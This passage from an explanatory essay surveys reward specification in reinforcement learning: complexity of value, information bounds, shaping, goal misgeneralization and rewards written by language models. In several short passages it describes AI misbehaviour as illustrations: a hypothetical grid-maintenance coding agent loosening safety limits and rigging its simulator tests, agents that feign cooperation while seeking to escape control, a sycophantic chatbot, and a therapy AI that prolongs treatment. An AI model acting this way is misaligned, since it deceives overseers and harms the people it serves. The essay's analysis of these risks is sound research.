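But Yudkowsky's rescue is already a narrow task. So is Soares's example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about, such as a dry floor. A commenter on *Complexity of value* similarly asks how to tell a powerful AI to paint all cars pink without making it fill galaxies with pink cars. The commenter grants that an AI limited to such tasks would avoid the problem if there were a simple, reliable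 way to separate their good outcomes from catastrophic ones.

The reply works best when both the agent's task and its abilities are narrow. The agent in the corridor can only move forward or stay where it is, so no reward, however badly written, could make it hurt anyone. A capable agent with access to the rest of the world has many more ways to complete the same task.

### Whether learned models already contain the answer

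Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already on the way to specifying human values adequately, meaning about as well as an ordinary person's judgment does. People can describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it is good, and a designer could use the answers as an agent's reward function. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values mainly shows that machines have to learn them, because writing them out by hand is hopeless.

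Barnett distinguishes this from the claims that a system understands human values and that it cares about them. A system that understands human values could still lie or stay silent when asked, so it might not be a usable specification. And a good specification does not make an agent care about what it specifies. MIRI researchers have replied that making the agent care was always the hard part. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the burning-building essay saying that it was about the complexity of what designers have to get the system to want, and that it never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Barnett accepts that MIRI expected AI to understand human values, but cites talks and papers in which its researchers also described specifying those values as difficult.

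In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also considers whether GPT-4 only predicts what moral people say. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes in the ordinary way, but adds that this does not guarantee the same for systems smarter than people.

Barnett's argument is strong against the idea that nobody can produce a usable specification, but it doesn't refute the premise that human values are complex, because a large network trained on an enormous amount of human writing is itself a long description. Ordinary human judgment may also be an inadequate standard, since a person who judges everyday cases well may misjudge strange ones, and a powerful optimizer will search for cases that score too high. Developers also often train on something narrower than values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and finds that most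 never define "values" and rely on preferences instead, which risks reducing complex ideas to choices between two options.

### Counting the bits

Marklund and colleagues try to quantify how much information about human values a reward must contain. They use mutual information, which cannot exceed the length of the designer's message.

In their model, the environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. An outcome can be a complete record of what happens, and the true reward assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. They call this kind of reward consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome. The designer sets the proxy reward without information about the environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

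Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe. One is V₀, the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a network with random weights will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.

In the other baseline, an agent that knows the environment well pursues an uninformed reward. If a superintelligent robot maximized the output of a random network, it would rearrange the world into whatever state the network scored highest, and that state would probably be terrible for people. The best expected true reward from optimizing an uninformed reward is V̄, and its standard deviation is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where both are close to 0 and V₀ is well above them.

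A catastrophe occurs when an agent's expected true reward is below a safety threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. An agent can cause a catastrophe without being as harmful as possible, because it only has to do worse than a threshold that random behaviour would meet.

One example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulation tests. Random edits would do little damage because people would be unlikely to accept them. A highly capable agent notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce the outage count but increase the risk of a massive blackout.

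### The theorem

A simple case from the paper, with numbers added, shows why the designer may need so many bits. Suppose that 1 in 100 outcomes is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. Nothing about an outcome reveals whether it is safe. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 lists, and the environment makes only one list attainable. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which one. The agent then picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

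Under a random proxy, this outcome is safe 1% of the time. To make it safe half the time, the designer has to supply about 2.3 bits for each list, or about 2,300 bits in total. With fewer bits, the agent falls below a 50% safety threshold and is safe less often than a random policy that is safe 60% of the time.

The general theorem has the same form:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂. For each outcome, a fully informed agent that tried to bring it about would succeed with some probability, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D(a ‖ b) measures how far a probability a is from a probability b, and equals a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The 2.3 bits in the example are D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), and 1/p corresponds to the number of lists.

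The inequality holds for every proxy whose expected true reward reaches V†, under two further assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. The true reward must also be independent of which outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, are attainable in the environment.

Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable. That would be prohibitive, but the theorem requires only enough information to steer the agent to some safe outcome, which can be much less than an exact description takes. Neither the fraction of outcomes that are safe nor p has been measured, but if they are one in a million and one in a billion, and the threshold is 0.5, then D is about 9 bits and the bound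 is about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. No one could write that by hand, but many training datasets are larger. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or p is far smaller than one in a billion.

### What the conclusion depends on

The theorem's most important assumption is that different outcomes are independent. This makes the true reward a table of random entries with no pattern, so the theorem assumes that human values are complex rather than proving it. If a few principles determined most of the entries, a short message could fill in the rest.

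Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a second theorem. The theorem assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and the rewards of different groups are unrelated. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

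That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent can almost always bring about some record of a year on the power grid in which the lights stay on, even though no agent can guarantee one exact record. If all such records formed one group, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink from billions of bits to a few. The strength of the theorem depends on how far judgments about one outcome carry over to others, which is also what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

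Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed. In the example with 1,000 lists, a designer who could wait to see which list was attainable would need 2.3 bits instead of 2,300. Marklund and colleagues therefore recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want from feedback on their actions, questions about uncertain outcomes and observations of the world. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updated proxy, continued learning helps only if the agent does no irreversible harm between updates.

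People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent can learn something about what they want by observing the world. For example, an agent that finds shutdown limits throughout a power grid has some evidence that somebody wanted them there. Observation would reveal little if the attainable outcomes were unrelated to the designer's wishes. Dropping that assumption would let the agent get some of its information without a message from the designer.

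The theorem also covers only rewards for outcomes. It does not apply to training a system to imitate people's actions, but imitation gives up the benefits of finding methods that people do not know, such as a new cure for cancer. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy perfectly, whereas developers often stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would behave as though it were still optimizing an objective.

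### Stopping at the right point

Limiting the agent's capabilities changes the result. Marklund and colleagues call their third theorem Goldilocks' Law, and it applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. A larger λ, the optimization pressure, lets the agent shift further toward policies with higher expected proxy reward.

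If the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward, then however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above 0 give an expected true reward above V₀. The proof uses a proxy made by adding random noise to a small multiple η of the true reward. As λ rises from 0, the expected true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies.

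For example, suppose one of two starting policies has an expected true reward of 0.6 and the other has 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Then V₀ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. With η at 0.1, the true reward initially rises by 0.001 for each unit of λ, so the guaranteed gain may be very small. The theorem also gives no method for finding a good λ, which is difficult when nobody can measure the true reward.

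### A compact reward can produce rich values

The values an agent learns can be more complex than the reward function it learns them from, so the reward may not need to contain everything the agent should care about. The discussion so far has assumed that it does. People may be the best example of this difference in complexity. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it concerns motivation, yet people come to care about particular friends, styles of music and ideas of justice.

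In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, considers human social instincts proof that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless. He thinks the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, with an innate reward function that treats pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and certain social events as good or bad. In his view, the brain learns a value function from these rewards and uses it to judge plans before carrying them out.

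Their key feature, on this account, is that the reward depends partly on what the person is thinking. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Such a function penalizes only detected lies, so the agent can learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie. Byrnes argues that this would eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control, and that nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist.

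Byrnes uses spiders to explain the alternative. Genes can build a detector that gives a negative reward when a large spider is in view, but not one that directly detects a nearby hidden spider. If the reward came from the visual detector alone, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has a predictor, which learns what usually sets off the detector and can trigger the negative reward on its own. The thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one closely enough to be unpleasant.

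The same mechanism could make a person feel good when they imagine a friend's approval. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans would then feel proud to wear them even when nobody is looking. The genome doesn't specify anything about jeans. The innate reward makes people sensitive to approval in general, and they learn from their surroundings what earns it. This is compatible with *Complexity of value*, which concerns AIs that have to be complete without learning anything further from people.

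*What Values May an AI Learn?*, which adopts Byrnes's theory, notes that nobody knows how to give an AI a similar reward for approval. It also suggests that psychopaths may be people in whom this reward is extremely weak. If so, a small change to a compact reward could greatly change the resulting values, so a compact reward would not necessarily be easy to get right. The underlying theory of the brain is still a proposal.

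A designer who copied the reward would still have to decide how closely the agent's values should follow it. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, because their value function assigns addiction a low value. Some take medication that blocks the reward. An AI whose values were similarly independent of its reward could be protected from errors in the reward, but it could also resist correction. Byrnes describes a danger in each direction. In over-sculpting, training fits the agent's desires so closely to the reward that the agent exploits the errors. In under-sculpting, the agent's values depend on accidents of early training and on how it extends familiar ideas to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution and considers stopping the learning after a set time too crude.

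### When the agent learns something simpler

Conversely, a detailed reward can produce a simple goal. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot that learns to predict the rewards people give its answers. Training favours rules that predict reward well and, among equally good predictors, those that are simpler for the network to learn. If the designers want honesty, the chatbot could predict reward by comparing each answer with its own beliefs or with what it thinks the user believes. The two comparisons are about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better because users sometimes penalize true answers that they think are wrong. The chatbot is therefore likely to learn to tell people what they already believe.

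*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) proposes that agents tend by default to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. The proposed reason is that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more combinations of parameters produce it. In a network with three parameters, for example, a goal that fixed one would occupy a surface and a goal that fixed two would occupy a line, and a search would be more likely to hit the surface. The post presents this as an intuition and suggests experiments to test it, such as retraining hundreds of slightly altered networks.

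"Simple and Rich Reward Functions" draws on three existing experiments, including one in CoinRun, an obstacle-course game, and one in a grid world with monsters. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran to the end without trying to collect it. In the grid world, agents were trained on short runs in which shields and apples were about equally important. On longer runs, they kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. "Collect shields and apples" is a simpler rule than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples", and the agents had little reason to learn the difference during the short runs.

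The third experiment rewards an agent for chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best long-run policy always leaves seven or eight. At first, the agent chops trees no matter how few remain. Later in the same continuous run, it learns to chop only when more than six are left. The pattern seems to hold across 256 repetitions.

This experiment limits the claim about simplicity. The agent began with a simple rule but abandoned it because chopping too many trees reduced its later rewards. Its goal may not have changed, since an agent that wanted only to chop as many trees as possible would behave the same way once it understood how they grow back. The experiment is better evidence that agents learn simple behaviour first than that they end up with simple goals.

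In CoinRun, running to the end and reaching the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing pushed the agent to pursue the coin rather than the simpler goal of running to the end. A longer reward function would not have helped, because the original one already rewarded reaching the coin. Training levels with the coin in different places would have made the simpler goal fail. Similarly, any detail a designer adds to a reward can influence what the agent learns only if it matters in some training situations. A designer also cannot assume that the simplest goal consistent with a person's behaviour is what that person wants.

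## Adding terms that help the agent learn

Many rewards contain terms for things the designer does not care about. The designer adds them because an agent that receives only the true reward may never discover how to earn it.

### Why an exact reward may teach nothing

DoorKey-8×8 is a grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With the built-in reward, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so the reward matches the task exactly. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this reward for 3,000 episodes, after which the agents succeeded in only 2.3% of attempts. When the reward also included hand-written bonuses for progress, the agents succeeded every time.

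In a smaller version of the grid, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without any bonuses, so the steps are not too hard to learn. But in the larger grid, an agent hardly ever reaches the goal by chance. Until it does, every action earns it 0, so it can't learn which actions are better. Suppose success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent acting at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. If it were rewarded for each correct choice as it made it, it would need about two tries per choice, or 40 in all.

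A language model starts this kind of training with abilities from earlier training, so it does not search at random, but it can run into the same problem. One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer fails, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. When each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of n answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of 16, this is 32% when p is 2.4%, and under 2% when p is 0.1%.

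Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded several models only when an answer contained the whole of a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training, reached 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the models, never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, either before or after training. The same reward worked when Qwen3-8B started from a higher probability. Fine-tuning it on examples that included the quote raised its starting probability to 43%, and training with the reward then raised that to 100%.

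### What partial credit adds

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit based on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the quote. With partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%.

They found a larger effect on a competition problem that asks how many integer pairs (x, y), with x and y between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A model with 7 billion parameters solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. In another run, a second language model checked the reasoning for five intermediate results and gave increasing credit for each one, which raised the success rate to 92.2%. This is close to the best case for partial credit, because the researchers knew the solution and chose the intermediate results for this one problem. Designers who train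 on thousands of problems can rarely provide feedback this accurate.

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on a model that solves puzzles by generating videos of the solution. The model had already learned from example videos. In one puzzle, the video must show a path through a maze. In another, FlowFree, coloured paths must connect pairs of endpoints and fill the grid without overlapping. The partial-credit reward for FlowFree is a weighted sum of four checks, including whether each colour forms a connected region and how much of the grid the paths cover.

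| Task | Success before training | After a success-only reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Competition problem, after fine-tuning on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Maze videos | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree videos | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

Partial credit made a large difference only where the model rarely succeeded at first. On mazes, nearly every group of 16 videos contains both successes and failures, so a success-only reward is enough. On FlowFree, the success-only reward never got the model above 2.6% in 1,000 training steps. Yet Qwen2-7B learned its quote from a similar starting point of 3.5%, so there is no fixed success rate below which a sparse reward stops working. Qwen2-7B could likely learn because the same quote is correct on every attempt, so each success makes the next one more likely, whereas every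 FlowFree puzzle has its own solution.

The effect of partial credit can also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a LLaMA model and a Qwen model to put up to eight missing paragraphs back into a long document in the right order. They compared rewarding only exact reconstructions with giving partial credit for each paragraph in the correct place. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess is almost never exactly right, but on average it puts one paragraph in the correct place, which earns an eighth of the full reward under partial credit. When tested on other tasks involving long texts, the LLaMA model did about as well with either reward, but the Qwen model did much worse when only exact reconstructions had been rewarded. Xiao and colleagues suspect that training became unstable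 because rewards were so rare, but they did not test this.

Partial credit can also hold an agent back. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B until it produced the film quote 14% of the time. Training with the success-only reward then raised this to 98.7%, while the reward based on edit distance left the model with fewer exact matches, probably because near misses already earned most of the credit. They also trained a model to avoid the correct answer to the competition problem. With partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

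### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

An obvious way to help the agent in the corridor is to give it a reward of 1 for every step forward, on top of the 1 for entering the goal, but if the agent can also step back, the best policy is then to never finish. With gamma at 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 for the steps and 0.81 for the goal, or 3.52. Moving from A to B and back forever earns 1 on every other step, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 and so on, or about 5.26.

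*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the same trick in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. A simulated bicycle rider earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it at varying distances.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

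γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and has to pay the gain back if it returns. On the direct path through the corridor, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(goal) − Φ(C)].

The terms for B and C cancel, leaving γ³Φ(goal) − Φ(A). If the goal's potential is 0, the total is −Φ(A), which depends only on where the agent started. The intermediate terms cancel in the same way on any other path to the goal. If the agent never finishes, the sum after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(A), where sₙ is its current state, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Every policy therefore receives the same total, so the ranking of policies does not change. This meets even the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues.

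If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, A, B, C and the goal have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The three forward steps earn extra rewards of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and 1.0. Their discounted sum is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.0. Stepping back from B to A earns −0.7, and an agent that moves between A and B forever also gets a discounted total of exactly 3.0. An agent that waits in A forever earns 0.3 on every step, which has the same discounted total. Only the agent that reaches the goal gets another 0.81 for doing so.

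The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The extra term must use the same discount factor as the agent. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a step forward adds 1 to the reward and a step back subtracts 1. When the agent steps forward and then back, the penalty comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9, so each round trip slightly increases the return. All the states in which an episode can end must also have the same potential. Suppose the corridor had a trapdoor next to A, and the designer gave it a potential of 5. Falling through it would add 0.9 × 5 + 3 = 7.5 to the return, more than the agent could ever get by walking to the goal.

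Shaping of this kind can't change which policy is best, but it does affect how quickly the agent finds it. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three cells. With that potential, the total reward for moving forward is always 0, and the reward for staying is negative, at −0.081 in A. An agent could then choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. A designer who already knew the value function would have little need for learning, so in practice the potential is a guess, and a bad guess can slow the agent down. If a wall blocked the direct route, a potential based on distance to the goal would penalize the first steps of the detour, and an agent with little training time might never complete it.

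### Rewards fitted to a limited agent

Potential-based shaping does not take the particular agent into account. In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) argues that the choice of reward should depend on the agent. The designer judges the agent by one reward function and may give it a different one to learn from. The optimal reward problem is to choose the learning reward so that the policy this particular agent learns has the highest possible expected return under the designer's own reward.

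An agent that can always find the best policy needs no reward other than the designer's own. A different reward can help only if the agent is bounded, meaning that it has too little computation, data or knowledge to find the best policy under the designer's reward. Sorg gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded only for winning. This feedback is so rare that the program may play better if it is also rewarded for taking the opponent's queen. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding captures, and they can also be right, because the effect of the bonus depends on how far ahead the program can look.

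The corridor shows the same dependence. Compare an agent that looks only one step ahead with one that plans perfectly.

| Reward | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that plans perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | sees no difference between its actions in A and B | walks to the goal |
| 1 at the goal, plus the potential-based term | walks to the goal | walks to the goal |
| 1 at the goal, plus 1 for each step forward | walks to the goal | goes back and forth forever |

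For the short-sighted agent, the crude bonus solves the optimal reward problem as well as any reward could, but it stops working when the designer gives the agent a better planner. Designers therefore need to recheck rewards that compensate for an agent's weaknesses whenever the agent improves or the learning algorithm changes.

Fitting the reward to the agent can still improve its performance. Sorg shows that for some agents and environments, even the best potential-based reward does worse than another reward that takes the agent's limits into account. One such reward penalizes an agent for entering situations that its model of the world predicts badly. Another gives it a bonus for visiting situations it is uncertain about, which under Sorg's assumptions makes exploration provably efficient. Sorg also gives an algorithm that adjusts the agent's reward while it runs. In several environments,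 this algorithm produced better agents than the designer's own reward did.

How well an exploration bonus works depends heavily on its size. Wang and colleagues tested one that rewards an agent for reaching states that a neural network has not yet learned to predict. In the small DoorKey grid, agents succeeded every time when the bonus had a weight of 0.01 but only 15% of the time when it had a weight of 0.1. In the larger grid, they succeeded less than 1% of the time at every weight tested.

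Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the problem in 2009, partly to explain why evolution gave animals rewards for things like food and play, which only indirectly help them reproduce. One of their test environments was Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world Booth and colleagues later used, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat.

The designer's reward would be 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for each step with it, whether or not the agent is thirsty. An agent learning from this reward gets nothing for drinking until it also happens to find the food and eat before it becomes thirsty again. Suppose the designer changes the reward for hungry steps to −0.05 when the agent is also thirsty and −0.01 when it is not. Drinking then immediately improves the reward. Staying at the water forever still gives −0.01 per step, which is worse than leaving to eat if the agent can manage to be fed on at least 4% of steps.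 The participant whose agent drank forever had in effect encouraged drinking too, but with a positive reward.

### When the agent treats means as ends

Being near the water is valuable because it leads to food. Rewarding the agent directly for being there confuses a state's reward with its value. Marklund and colleagues prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous.

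The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

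With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves spends on average 15 steps in the common state and one step at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Suppose the proxy gives 2 at the instrumental goal instead of −1, a tenth of what it gives at the terminal goal. Staying there then earns a proxy reward of 2 per step, while always moving earns only 22 every 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays and gets the lowest possible average true reward.

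In the theorem, r is the true reward and V is the value function of the best policy. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling by a positive factor, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The theorem says that for any fixed minimum degree, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy has an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.13 is enough. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, it takes only about 0.002.

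Potential-based shaping can use the same information safely. It rewards the agent for the increase in value when the agent reaches the instrumental goal, adds nothing while the agent stays there, and subtracts the whole gain when the agent returns to the common state. The danger comes from rewarding the level of value at every step rather than changes in it.

Designers can make this mistake without writing a bonus if they learn the reward from people's choices, because those choices reflect what people expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, an assistant that concludes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream. A standard way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assume that they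 prefer the clip with more reward. But people may judge each clip by its reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this case, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the clips being compared show single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this learned reward stays at the instrumental goal even when M is only slightly above 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

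Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their sessions would probably be high for the one-minute successes. Curing the patient would end the sessions, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

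The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the agent cannot revisit the most rewarding states often but can linger in valuable states whose own reward is low. They have not proved this, and they acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. A safe form may also stop being safe when a model only approximates it. A reward equal to each action's advantage, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available, leaves the best policy unchanged. But Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on approximations of this reward did poorly in several environments.

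### Rewards written by language models

Choosing extra terms by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have started using language models to do it. In a system called Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each function, keeps the best function, and gives the model statistics from training so it can write improved versions.

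*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares Eureka with human designers on 12 tasks in which a simulated robot handles objects on a table. Robots that received a reward only for success completed 17% of their attempts. They completed 74% with dense rewards written by the benchmark's human designers and 87% with Eureka's rewards. The paper's own system, RDA, reached 90%. RDA also uses a model to describe what went wrong in videos of the trained robot.

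Success rates don't measure how a robot succeeds. On four harder tasks, a simulated humanoid trained with Eureka's rewards often succeeded in unintended ways, such as throwing a package it was supposed to push gently. Under one of RDA's early rewards, the robot pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model detected this in the videos and multiplied the reward for forward motion by a measure of how firmly both hands touched the box, so that pushing without both hands earned nothing. A separate language model rated how well the robots followed their instructions on a scale from 0 to 1. RDA's robots averaged 0.70 and Eureka's 0.47, although Eureka's succeeded slightly more often. Part of the gap may come from the rating method, because RDA had used a similar judge to select its rewards.

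Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write extra reward terms for a range of grid worlds. In one condition it wrote the reward once, and in another it was warned about common mistakes and could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs.

| Task | No extra terms | Written by people | Written once by the model | Revised by the model |
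|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no extra terms. On DoorKey-8×8, success depended heavily on the particular reward. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on one of the model's rewards, the standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 percentage points. Across ten different rewards by the same model, it was 47.5 points, because most rewards either worked or failed almost completely.

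One of the failed rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With gamma at 0.99, these bonuses can add up to 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Other rewards failed because the model got details of the environment wrong, such as which number stands for which action.

Better instructions fixed much of this without revision. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete description of the environment and a list of typical mistakes, Haiku's first attempts reached 79% on DoorKey-8×8, Claude Opus 5's reached 91%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's reached 99.5%. Revision still raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

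Automatic revision can also make a good reward worse. One of the warnings appears when an agent collects a lot of reward but rarely succeeds. Two simulated locomotion tasks do not define success, so the recorded success rate was always 0 and the warning appeared every time. In response, the model removed terms that had been helping. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, agents trained on these revised rewards scored 525, while agents trained on the built-in reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882.

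### When extra terms are worth their risk

Before adding anything, a designer can train on the plain reward and see how often the agent succeeds. If it already succeeds often, as in the maze videos and LavaGap, extra terms will help little and may do harm. If it almost never succeeds, the designer can raise its chances without changing the reward. On Hopper, more training was enough. For the competition problem, the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, and training with a success-only reward then took it to 86%. Starting with easier tasks can also help. Xiao and colleagues' models did better when training began with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight than when the same documents came in random order.

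If the agent still needs help, the designer can limit how much harm the extra terms could do. The limit on the damage from omitted terms also applies to added ones. If the added terms total between 0 and W, a policy that maximizes the combined reward has a regret of at most W. A single bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key can lower the true return by at most 0.2. For the bonus of 0.02 per forward step, W is 2, which is more than the whole task is worth. For potential-based terms the limit is zero, because every policy collects the same amount from them. They are the natural first choice when the designer can roughly estimate how promising each state is.

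The bound assumes that the rest of the reward is correct and that the agent finds the best policy for the combined reward. Real agents often settle on a worse policy, and a repeated bonus makes it easy to settle on repeating the rewarded step. A bonus given only once per episode removes that incentive, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route the agent chooses.

Some useful terms fit neither form, such as credit for correct steps in a proof. Clay and colleagues found that partial credit helped their weak models most and held back one model that could already succeed. This suggests using such terms early, while full success is rare, and then switching to a reward for success alone, but they did not test that switch within a single training run.

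## Combining several terms into one reward

When a reward has a main term and extra terms, the designer needs a rule for combining them into a single number. Even with the same terms, the choice of rule can determine whether the agent behaves well.

Suppose a language model solves mathematics problems and gets two scores, each 0 or 1. The main score is for correctness and the secondary one is for brevity. Here are four ways to combine them.

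| Answer | Plain sum | Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | Both required | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong and short | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| right and long | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| right and short | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum fixes the trade-off between its terms. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, correctness always counts nine times as much as brevity. A gate adds the secondary term only when the answer satisfies the main one, so a wrong answer gets no credit for being brief. That is reasonable for brevity, but it would be a bad rule for politeness, because a wrong answer would score 0 whether or not it insulted the user.

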